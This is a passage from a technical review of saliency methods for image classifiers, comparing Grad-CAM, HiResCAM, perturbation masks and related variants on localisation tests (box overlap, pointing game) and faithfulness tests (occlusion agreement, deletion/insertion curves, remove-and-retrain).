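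The theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer, and it concerns an average over random networks. In these networks, the weighted sum at a given position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. For any unseen cell, about half of the random networks would therefore give a value of zero. The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM's formula prevents it from highlighting unused regions, but the experiment is better evidence about trained networks.

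### Other ways to weight a feature map

Since 2017, researchers have proposed many variants of Grad-CAM, most of which calculate the channel weights differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran several of them on the same images.

| Method | How it sets the weights | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean of the derivatives | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean of the derivatives, counting cells with higher activations more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
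| Grad-CAM++ | Mean of the positive derivatives, adjusted with higher-order derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image when the enlarged feature map serves as a mask | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights whose combined map, used as a mask, gives the highest score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
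| HiResCAM | A separate derivative for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and HiResCAM have the lowest scores, but the first two are hardly better than Grad-CAM. Neither of those two uses gradients, so the fault comes from applying one weight to a whole feature map, not from the gradient itself.

Ablation-CAM makes the same mistake in the two-map example. Setting the first feature map to zero lowers the logit from 3.2 to −0.8, a drop of 1.25 times the original value. Setting the second to zero raises it to 4.0, which gives a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is

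$$1.25\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&-0.5\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both weights correctly measure the effect of deleting the feature map. But the bottom-right cell ends up as bright as the top-left one, because deleting the whole map at once doesn't show which of its cells mattered.

Grad-CAM++ may do worse than Grad-CAM because it ignores negative derivatives, so its channel weights are never negative. The activations in this network are never negative either, so no channel can cancel the brightness another adds in the unseen strip. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since Score-CAM's weights are also all positive and it did better than Grad-CAM. The differences between these methods are small compared with the variation between images, so the ranking may not carry over to other networks.

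### Averaging imposes a flat pattern

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, describe mathematically what the averaging discards. They arrange the derivatives in a table $G$ with one row for each of the $N$ cells and one column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces every entry in a column with the column's mean:

$$W_{\text{GC}}=\frac1N\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}G$$

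where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. In geometric terms, this projects the derivatives onto a uniform spatial pattern. Of all the tables with constant columns, it is the closest to $G$, but it assumes in advance that a channel matters equally everywhere.

Their error bound concerns small changes in the activations. If the activations change by $\Delta A$, the score changes by approximately $\langle G,\Delta A\rangle$, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A map with the weights $W$ predicts a change of $\langle W,\Delta A\rangle$, and the two differ by at most

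$$\big|\langle G,\Delta A\rangle-\langle W,\Delta A\rangle\big|\le\lVert G-W\rVert\,\lVert\Delta A\rVert$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the weights match the derivatives. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compare Grad-CAM with all weightings in which the channels share one spatial pattern, each scaling it by its own constant. Singular value decomposition finds the best such pattern for a given image. Grad-CAM's bound is never lower than the bound for this pattern, and the two are equal only when Grad-CAM's flat pattern is also a best choice.

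In the two-map example, $\lVert G-W\rVert$ is 0.93 for Grad-CAM, 0.40 for the best shared pattern and 0 for HiResCAM. That shared pattern puts all its weight on the top-left cell, so it produces the same map as HiResCAM after the ReLU.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method keeps up to three of the strongest patterns and combines maps from two layers. On real images, the strongest pattern alone accounted for only 30–35% of the sum of the squared derivatives, so a flat pattern cannot account for more than that. HiResCAM keeps all the derivatives, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prefer to drop the weaker patterns because this locates objects better. They acknowledge that this makes the map more concentrated but loses some accuracy about the score, and HiResCAM is more faithful than their method by their error bound.

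The bound covers only small changes, so it does not predict the effect of deleting a whole region. But it does show that averaging the derivatives is harmless when they are the same everywhere.

### Networks in which the fault disappears

In ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, the pooling after the last convolutional layer makes each channel's derivatives the same at every position in that layer. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, CAM and Grad-CAM all give the same map at this layer.

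In the pooled version of the two-map example, the bottom-right cell does contribute to the logit, and HiResCAM marks it too. Grad-CAM's original formula is therefore correct for this design, but it can highlight regions the network did not use if the network treats positions differently.

This limits what the experiments show. Draelos and Carin had to leave global average pooling out of their ResNet and DenseNet variants, because otherwise the two methods would have given the same maps. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a modified VGG with part of its grid blocked. They justify the single linear layer in their theorem as the dominant design since ResNet, but a ResNet pools its feature maps before that layer. It therefore cannot use the upper half of the grid while ignoring the lower half, so the theorem does not describe it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNets to future work.

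The fault can still occur in ordinary VGG and AlexNet networks, where the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position. None of these experiments measures how often Grad-CAM marks an unused region in an unmodified VGG, so the fault's frequency there is unknown.

The exemption for ResNets is also limited to the feature maps that go directly into the pooling. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNets, which also end in global average pooling, but their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differed. They had taken the feature maps from before the last activation function, Swish, whose slope depends on its input. The derivatives therefore vary from cell to cell, which probably explains the difference. Using an earlier layer of a ResNet can bring the fault back in a similar way.

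Changing the pooling can also affect whether Grad-CAM highlights regions the network did not use. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) tests attribution methods on two-by-two grids of photographs. The network processes each photograph separately and has a separate final classifier for each, so the score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to reveal whether a method marks everything that looks like the class.

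Grad-CAM fails this test if it computes one channel weight for the whole grid. The derivatives are zero outside the top-left quarter, but their mean over the grid is nonzero, and Grad-CAM multiplies the channel's entire feature map by that mean. If the top-left and bottom-right pictures both show dogs, Grad-CAM will highlight both. Rao and colleagues ran the test on versions of VGG11 and ResNet18, so even a ResNet can have this problem when its pooling covers only part of the grid.

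A simple check is to compare the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps before the ReLU. If they agree, averaging the gradients did not change the map for that image. If they differ and the network has a single linear layer after the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM shows the true contributions. If the network has several non-linear layers there, a difference is a reason to doubt the Grad-CAM map, but it does not prove that the HiResCAM map is right.

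### One cell depends on many pixels

Even when all three methods agree, they identify cells in a late layer, not pixels in the image. By that layer, the convolutional layers have already mixed information from different places in the image. Rao and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM at the last layer explains only a fraction of the network, which is much easier than explaining all of it.

The area of the image that can influence a cell is its receptive field. One 3 by 3 filter covers 3 pixels in each direction, and a second one on top of it extends this to 5. After a layer that halves the grid, each further 3 by 3 filter adds 4 pixels, then 8 after the next halving, and so on. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula

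$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the step by which layer $i$ moves its filter.

Each cell in VGG-16's final 7 by 7 grid has a receptive field 212 pixels wide, but an enlarged heatmap draws the cell on a patch only 32 pixels wide. In ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so even a corner cell can depend on every pixel. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cell and does not establish which pixels in the receptive field made it active.

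In the network with the unseen strip, Grad-CAM marks unused pixels, but HiResCAM also leaves out many that the network can use. The network uses only the upper five rows of its grid, and HiResCAM's enlarged map is zero from pixel row 89 downwards. But the network can still use everything down to row 170. The 82 rows in between make up 37% of the image, and an animal there could affect the score without HiResCAM marking it.

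The placement is usually more accurate than these figures suggest. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the area with a noticeable influence on a cell is only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. Pixels near the centre have more paths through the network to the cell, so influence falls off towards the edges roughly along a bell curve. A bright cell over a dog's head is therefore reasonable evidence that something near the head mattered, but it doesn't rule out influence from further away.

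Some designs break this pattern, such as DeepLab, an object-outlining network whose filters skip pixels at regular intervals. Mucsányi and colleagues report that its receptive fields look like chequerboards, and so do its CAM maps, even when the object is in one place. They note that in the worst case, a map may not mark the responsible pixel at all.

Jalwana and colleagues point out that when a map is enlarged from 7 by 7 cells to 224 by 224 pixels, interpolation produces 99.9% of the values. Bilinear interpolation also sets each pixel's brightness from only the nearest cells, although more distant cells may depend on that pixel too. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore spreads each cell's value over the image in a bell curve that matches the effective receptive field. This represents the uncertainty more realistically, but the curve shows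 only where influence could have come from, and the evidence in a particular photograph may lie to one side of the curve's center.

Grad-CAM locates small objects least accurately. The peak of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell, so an object smaller than a cell can fall between the possible peaks. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' brain scans, pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average, or 0.9 cells of an 8 by 8 grid. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans, about as often as a random point would. The figure for HiResCAM was 5.7%, so better weights helped only a little.

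An earlier layer locates contributions more precisely because it has smaller receptive fields and a finer grid, but its maps are noisier and less specific to the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) introduces RefineCAM, which suppresses the noise by multiplying these finer maps by maps from deeper layers. HiResCAM's guarantee also no longer holds at an earlier layer, because more non-linear layers lie between the map and the score. For a ResNet, the user therefore chooses between exact contributions from coarse cells whose location in the image is approximate and approximate contributions whose location is more precise.

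## Which method locates objects better?

Neither method consistently locates objects better. In published comparisons, the better method depends on the test, the network and the settings of the mask search, and most of the differences are small. Researchers mainly use two tests, one based on a box drawn from the heatmap and the other based only on the heatmap's highest point.

### Drawing a box

In the box test, the researcher picks a threshold, keeps the part of the heatmap above it and draws the tightest box around that part. The box passes if its overlap with the annotated box, measured as intersection over union, is at least 0.5:

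$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

In the made-up animal example, the head fills 10% of the image and the body 40%. Suppose the annotated box fits the whole animal exactly. The mask for λ = 0.5 covers only the head, so its IoU is 10/50 = 0.2 and it fails. The mask for λ = 0.05 covers the head and the body, and passes with an IoU of 1. Yet the mask that fails arguably better shows what the network relied on, since removing the head alone destroys most of the score.

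Selvaraju and colleagues ran the box test on ImageNet with VGG-16. They counted an image as correct only if the network's top class was right and the box passed. Grad-CAM had an error of 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM on its rebuilt version of VGG-16. When the correct class only had to be among the network's top five, CAM had the lower error, at 45.14% compared with 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM narrowly beats CAM on the top class because it uses the original network, which classifies more accurately than the one rebuilt for CAM. The original network got the top class wrong for 30.38% of the images, and the rebuilt one for 33.40%. Among correctly classified images, the box failed for about 37.5% with Grad-CAM and 35.7% with CAM, so the figures don't show that Grad-CAM's maps fit objects more closely.

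Fong and Vedaldi compared masks with Grad-CAM on about 50,000 ImageNet images, using GoogLeNet. They supplied the correct label, so classification mistakes did not count, and their error rates cannot be set beside those of Selvaraju and colleagues. They tried three ways of setting the threshold:

- by value, which keeps everything above a fixed share of the map's range;
- by energy, which keeps the brightest pixels that together hold a fixed share of the map's total;
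- by mean, which keeps everything above a multiple of the map's average.

For each method and rule, Fong and Vedaldi chose the best cut-off on separate images. The last column, from their supplementary material, gives the errors for masks made with the default settings.

| Threshold rule | Grad-CAM | Masks, altered settings | Masks, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 48.1% | 44.0% | 48.4% |
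| Energy | 48.0% | 43.1% | 46.1% |
| Mean | 47.5% | 43.2% | 46.0% |

The masks lead by 4 to 5 points under every rule with the altered settings. With the default settings, they lead by less than 2 points under two rules and fall slightly behind under the third, so most of the lead comes from tuning the search for this task.

The altered search lowers the probabilities of the network's top five classes together instead of just one, because Fong and Vedaldi wanted the mask to cover more of the object. It also uses an area penalty ten times stronger and lowers the smoothness power β from 3 to 2, which gives sharper masks. Targeting five classes makes sense for drawing boxes, but the resulting mask no longer explains the score of a single class. In their pictures of sunglasses, the altered masks showed what else had influenced the network's output.

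The threshold rule can also change the ranking. Fong and Vedaldi's altered masks had a lower error rate than the plain pixel gradient under the value rule (44.0% vs. 46.0%) but a higher one under the mean rule (43.2% vs. 41.7%). Although the gradient map is diffuse, it also gave better boxes than Grad-CAM under the mean rule.

Choosing a threshold this way also requires annotated boxes, which someone who trained a classifier on image labels alone may not have. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that the best threshold varies with the network and the dataset, and that using annotated boxes to find it overstates how well a method would do without them. *Region-CAM* (2025) also found that its localisation results depended on the threshold, but its maps beat those of all three comparison methods at every threshold, which is more convincing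 than a lead at a single tuned one.

The same problem affects research on locating objects more generally. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that methods meant to learn from image labels alone have used annotated boxes to select their settings. Under the same protocol, the five newest methods did not improve much on CAM, and none of the existing methods matched a simple baseline trained directly on those annotations. For anyone who has some annotated boxes and only wants more boxes, training on them is probably better than tuning a saliency map.

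### Pointing at the object

The pointing game, which needs no threshold, tests whether a map can pick out one kind of object in a crowded scene. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). The experimenter chooses a class present in the picture, computes the map for it and finds the map's highest point. A point on any object of that class is a hit, and the score is the average hit rate over the classes. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object to avoid penalising coarse maps too heavily.

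Zhang and colleagues used two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC, with 20 kinds of object, and COCO, with 80. Because many objects in VOC are large and central, always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% there, compared with 27.7% on COCO. They therefore also report results on a "difficult" subset of each collection, in which the named class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Pointing at the centre scores 42.6% on the difficult images in VOC and 19.4% on those in COCO.

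A map can do well in one test and badly in the other. Zhang and colleagues' own method, excitation backpropagation, sends a signal for the class back through the connections that raise a score. Its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class", which leaves only the most distinctive parts, such as an elephant's head. Marking the head is enough to point at the elephant but not to draw a box around it. With GoogLeNet, the contrastive version raised the pointing score on COCO from 43.6% to 53.8% but also raised the error in the box test from 38.7% to 57.0%.

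In 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found the same conflict among variants of Grad-CAM. They used 1,401 VOC photographs, in which the objects filled 44% of the image on average. They measured how much the annotated boxes overlapped with the part of each map above half its maximum value.

| Method | Pointing game | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 94.7% | 26.1% |
| HiResCAM | 91.4% | 34.8% |
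| Grad-CAM | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 88.2% | 42.8% |

The two rankings are exactly reversed. A diffuse map fills more of a large box, while a concentrated one is more likely to have its peak on the object. For objects covering less than a tenth of the image, SVD-Fusion CAM, the method the paper proposes, also had the highest overlap.

The 2017 masks had no advantage at pointing to objects. Fong and Vedaldi tested them with GoogLeNet on about 20,000 COCO images, again with the altered settings.

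| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.93% | 17.86% |
| Masks, altered settings | 37.49% | 30.64% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10% | 30.59% |
| Best of many blurred discs | 42.31% | 33.87% |
| Occlusion with a grey square | 44.50% | 36.45% |
| Occlusion with a blurred disc | 45.41% | 37.45% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 50.95% | 41.99% |

Grad-CAM leads by 3.6 points on all images, and the two methods tie on the difficult ones. The supplementary material gives 36.40% and 28.21% for the default masks, which would put them behind Grad-CAM on both sets. But the main paper lists the same two numbers for the pixel gradient, so one pair may be a copying error.

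Here too, changing the rules can change which method scores higher. In this table, contrastive excitation backpropagation is almost 10 points ahead of Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues, who also used a GoogLeNet trained on COCO, had found Grad-CAM ahead by 70.58% to 60.30%. They tested maps for the network's top five classes and counted a hit if the map for an absent class stayed below a threshold. Unlike the original game, their version therefore also tests whether maps stay weak when the object is missing.

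### How a binary mask can point

A mask may not have a single highest point, because the 2017 search clips its values to between 0 and 1 and many pixels can share the extreme value. Fong and Vedaldi therefore took the average position of the tied pixels. If a mask covered two separate dogs equally, this average could fall on the grass between them.

The problem is worse for extremal perturbations, the 2019 method with a fixed mask area, because it pushes every value towards 0 or 1. Even a mask that keeps only 1.8% of a 224 by 224 image has about 900 pixels tied for the highest value. Fong and colleagues solved this by computing four masks for each class, with areas from 2.5% to 20% for VOC and from 1.8% to 10% for COCO, where objects are smaller. They added the masks together, so each pixel's value was the number of masks that included it. They then applied a Gaussian blur with a width of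 9% of the image's shorter side, which moves the peak towards the middle of the area where the masks agree.

The test therefore scores a heatmap built from four masks rather than the single mask a user would normally look at. The list of areas also gives the method information about the likely size of the objects.

Fong and colleagues ran this version and Grad-CAM on the same networks. Each cell gives the score for all images, then the score for the difficult ones.

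| Images and network | Extremal perturbations | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG16 | 88.0% / 76.1% | 86.6% / 74.0% |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 88.9% / 78.7% | 90.4% / 82.3% |
| COCO, VGG16 | 51.5% / 45.9% | 54.2% / 49.0% |
| COCO, ResNet50 | 56.5% / 51.5% | 57.3% / 52.3% |

Grad-CAM is more accurate in three of the four comparisons, though only by 0.8 to 2.7 points when measured on all images. Meaningful Perturbation is more accurate on VOC with VGG16, but the gain hardly justifies thousands of optimisation steps for someone who only needs a point on the object.

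Grad-CAM's score on COCO rose from 41.10% in the first comparison to 54.2% and 57.3% in the second, although its formula was the same. The networks were different, and the 2017 test used only about half of the validation images and forced every image into a 224 by 224 square. Fong and Vedaldi report that using half of the images and averaging tied points changed the results of several methods by less than one percentage point. The resizing had a larger effect. The pixel gradient on GoogLeNet scored 42.6% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 36.40% in Fong and Vedaldi's, a drop larger than the gap between the masks and Grad-CAM. A higher score in a later paper is therefore weak evidence about the methods unless the whole set-up is the same.

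The treatment of ties still affects results. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. Under that rule, a binary mask would succeed by touching the object with a single pixel. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP, which give whole segments of the image the same value, lost most of their advantage when a single tied pixel, drawn at random, had to lie on the object. Averaging every map over 16-by-16-pixel squares in the same study brought the leading methods' scores closer together, and Grad-CAM was then among the best on ResNet-50.

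### Why small objects are hard

Fong and Vedaldi partly blame the smoothness penalty for their method's trouble with very small objects. The penalty is larger when the mask has to drop close to 0 within a small area. An edge that falls from 1 to 0 over four cells adds about 0.06 per row to the default penalty before weighting, while the same drop over two cells adds 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25. The search may then produce a mask that falls only part of the way to 0 or one that spreads over the background, and either can move the highest point off the object.

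To find out whether the fault lay in the idea of looking for a small, damaging region or in their way of searching for one, Fong and Vedaldi blurred the image with 784 discs of random size and position. Among the 10% of discs that lowered the score most, they chose the smallest and pointed at its centre. This method, listed in the table as "best of many blurred discs", beat both the masks and Grad-CAM. They conclude that the idea is sound, even if such a region is hard to find with their search. But the discs had some advantage, because they drew the sizes and vertical positions from distributions fitted to the objects in COCO's training images.

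For Grad-CAM's coarse grid, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when an object is too small. If it covers a share $\rho$ of the image and the grid has $H$ by $W$ cells, it occupies about

$$n=\rho HW$$

cells. Since the map can peak only at the centre of a cell, an object must be at least two cells wide and two cells high to be sure of containing a possible peak. The last layer alone should therefore be enough for objects of about four cells or more. On a 7 by 7 grid, this is 8% of the image, and on a 14 by 14 grid 2%.

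The 2017 masks use a 28 by 28 grid, on which four cells cover 0.5% of the image. If grid resolution were the main obstacle to locating small objects, the masks should do much better than Grad-CAM on them. But the two methods tied on the difficult COCO images, which suggests that the masks' penalties and smoothing cancel most of the benefit of the finer grid.

One remedy for Grad-CAM's coarse grid is to add a map from an earlier layer with a finer one. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' SVD-Fusion CAM does this, and it helps small objects much more than large ones. On VOC, adding the second layer raised the pointing score by 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. For larger objects, the benefit faded or became a loss, depending on the measure. This shift occurred at an object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells,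 close to the predicted four.

These gains don't apply to ordinary Grad-CAM, because SVD-Fusion CAM weights each cell of a feature map separately, while Grad-CAM uses one weight for the whole map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also combined the layers for SVD-Grad-CAM, which also uses one weight per map. The table gives the pointing scores.

| Weights | Photographs, one layer | Photographs, two layers | Brain scans, one layer | Brain scans, two layers |
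|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per feature map | 90.0% | 90.5% | 20.5% | 18.7% |
| One per cell | 91.2% | 94.7% | 25.8% | 43.3% |

The tumours in the brain scans covered about 3% of the image on average. A finer layer should help most with objects this small, but with one weight per feature map, it made the result slightly worse.

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, had found a similar pattern on VOC. They tried several ways of combining maps from different depths and reported the best. Combining maps raised Grad-CAM's pointing score from 90.3% to 90.5% on ResNet50 but lowered it from 86.6% to 80.6% on VGG16. It raised the score for the cell-by-cell product of gradient and activation, which is HiResCAM without the ReLU, from 90.2% to 91.2% on ResNet50 and from 86.4% to 86.9% on VGG16.

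At most of ResNet50's earlier layers, Grad-CAM located objects less accurately than choosing the centre of the image. One proposed explanation is that early feature maps respond to dogs and cats alike, so only the gradients distinguish them. Grad-CAM loses this information when it averages the gradients.

*Winsor-CAM* (2025) did get better results from earlier layers, by combining Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers and limiting outlying values at a percentile the user chooses. It beat last-layer Grad-CAM on VOC and, for most networks and measures, on medical images of polyps. One exception was VGG16 on the polyp images, where the average IoU was 0.264 for Winsor-CAM and 0.265 for Grad-CAM. Winsor-CAM also mostly beat a plain average of the layers on the polyp images, so how the layers are combined seems to matter as much as which ones are included.

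*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tested Grad-CAM along with several other methods and found that localisation scores did not reliably rise with model size.

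## How is faithfulness tested, and how do the two methods fare?

Both methods do reasonably well in most tests of faithfulness, but the tests do not reliably rank them. The basic difficulty, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, is that if anyone knew what was important to a network, there would be no need to estimate it. Researchers therefore check something that should follow from a faithful map, such as a fall in the score when they delete the marked pixels.

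### Agreement with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their standard for faithfulness. They masked patches of an image, recorded how much the network's score changed, and compared these changes with the Grad-CAM map by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged the correlation over 2,510 PASCAL VOC images.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
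|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. It scores higher than its rivals, but its correlation of 0.254 is low. The square of 0.254 is about 0.06, so the ordering in one map accounts for only around 6% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Covering a patch of empty sky hardly changes the classifier's score, so the order of the unimportant patches is close to random, and this lowers the correlation even for a map that ranks the important patches correctly.

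Occlusion is also a doubtful standard because it is itself a perturbation method and misses evidence that appears twice in an image. If an occlusion map left two dogs almost blank for this reason, a Grad-CAM map that marked both would agree poorly with it, even though both dogs are evidence for the class.

### The smallest box that suppresses the score

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether a map identifies a small region that strongly affects the classifier's output. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, thresholded it at eleven levels, and drew the tightest box around what remained at each level. Then they blurred the image inside the box and measured GoogLeNet's probability for the class. For each method, they looked for the smallest box that lowered this probability by a given amount.

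Suppression here means the drop in the score as a share of the drop caused by blurring the whole image. If the original image scores 0.90 and the fully blurred one 0.02, a box achieves 80% suppression when it lowers the score to about 0.20. The paper's formula gives 0 for the original image and −1 for the fully blurred one, so 80% suppression corresponds to −0.8.

On average, the masks gave the smallest boxes at 80, 90, 95 and 99% suppression. This confirms that the search finds small regions with a strong effect. The test is less fair as a comparison between methods, because it uses the same network, blur and kind of score as the search that produced the masks. A correct map also scores worse if the evidence lies in two separate places. If two dogs are at opposite ends of a picture, the tightest box around both covers nearly everything between them.

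In one picture of a truck, contrastive excitation backpropagation highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box there, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box based on their own mask lowered it sharply. It would therefore be wrong to read the first heatmap as showing that the bumper supported that probability. But this was a softmax probability, so it may have risen because the blur weakened some other class more than it weakened "truck". The logits would have shown whether this happened.

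### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) replaced the box with a curve, and versions of its test are now common. For the deletion score, the tester ranks all pixels by the map and sets them to a constant value a few at a time, starting with the most important. After each step, the tester runs the network again and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a low area is good because it means the probability fell early.

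To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the head of the animal in the earlier example fills 10% of the image and its body fills 40%. One map ranks the head first, another ranks the body first, and both rank the background last. Suppose also that the score is 0 when none of the image is left.

| Share removed | Score, head first | Score, body first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.10 | |
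| 40% | | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Area, with straight lines between the points | 0.09 | 0.40 |

For insertion, the tester instead restores pixels to a blurred image, as in Qi and colleagues' test of their masks, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image because uncovering an oval region on a plain canvas could lead the network to classify it as a balloon, and blur makes such errors less likely. They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

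RISE runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks whose copies get a high score. The paper that introduced RISE compared it with three other methods on the ImageNet validation images.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
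| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

Grad-CAM is close to LIME and a little behind RISE, which needed 8,000 runs of the network per image on ResNet50. Grad-CAM also beats occlusion in every column. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the standard in their test, so a map that matched it perfectly might have done worse here than Grad-CAM. The two studies may have used different patches, but the result is another reason not to treat occlusion as the truth.

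According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a map scores better on deletion if it picks out the decisive region sharply, and better on insertion if it is more spread out and includes secondary evidence. In the paper's experiments, a finer grid improved deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened insertion from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to a real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image.

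Sharpness improves a map's deletion score only if the marked pixels are connected. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the two-layer version of their method did worse at deletion on brain scans than most of the methods they compared it with, although its maps located tumours better. They explain that a finely structured map marks scattered pixels, and removing these damages the image less than cutting a hole of the same area. They recommend the coarser one-layer version when deletion matters most, but its better score doesn't show that the finer map was wrong.

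### Why deletion favours masks made by deletion

A mask from the deletion game has an advantage in these tests because of how it is defined. Each point on a deletion curve is the class score after a certain share of the image is removed, and the deletion version of extremal perturbations searches for the mask that gives the lowest such score at a fixed area. If the test used the same blur, score and set of smooth masks, and the search worked perfectly, no other map could do better at that area, even one made from a complete and correct account of the network's reasoning.

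Losing to a mask in such a test is weak evidence against Grad-CAM, because the mask was optimized for much the same thing that the test measures. If the mask lost, this would show that its search had failed or that the test differed from the search in an important way.

If faithfulness only means predicting what happens when someone blurs a region, the best mask is correct by definition, and the test measures how close the search came to it. That definition is reasonable for someone who cares about blurring, but it does not help someone who wants to know which parts of an ordinary, unblurred photograph the network used, because the lowest score may come from an artefact. The swirls on the espresso cup brought the score to zero, and that mask would have done extremely well in a test that applied it unchanged.

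The advantage shrinks as the test's edits become less like those used in the search. Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test replaces pixels with a constant value instead of blurring them, and Fong and Vedaldi went partway towards this by reusing their masks with constant colour and noise. RISE has a similar advantage in the deletion test, which sets pixels to zero, because RISE darkens pixels to zero to make its maps. But occlusion also edits the image and came last, so editing the image does not guarantee a good score.

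Optimising for a measure of faithfulness can also produce a meaningless map. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes how Poppi and colleagues used an intentionally wrong map, called Fake-CAM, to beat leading methods on existing measures. A high score on one of those measures is therefore not enough to show that a map describes the network.

### Retraining after removal

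A second problem with deletion is that the edited images are unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect by replacing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. A ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs got 0.5% of these images right. A ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way got 63.53% right, compared with 76.68% when both the training and test images were normal. Most of the information had survived the damage, so the first network failed mainly because the images were so different from its training data.

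Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the pixels it ranks in the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. The tester then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting, and measures their accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the method that produced the maps.

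Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only 4 carried information. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, so this ranking looked good, but with retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone. On photographs, three popular methods, including the plain pixel gradient and guided backpropagation, did no better under ROAR than a random ranking.

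Hooker and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor masks, but later work did on CIFAR-10, whose small images make so much retraining practical. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that Grad-CAM and two versions of the paper's own method clearly beat the rest. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) compared Grad-CAM directly with extremal perturbations. Both did well, and slightly better than InputIBA, the paper's own method. With guided backpropagation and two other methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone.

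The 2021 paper suggests that both methods may owe their lead to smoothness. It reports that smoothed InputIBA maps did about as well as the other two methods' maps.

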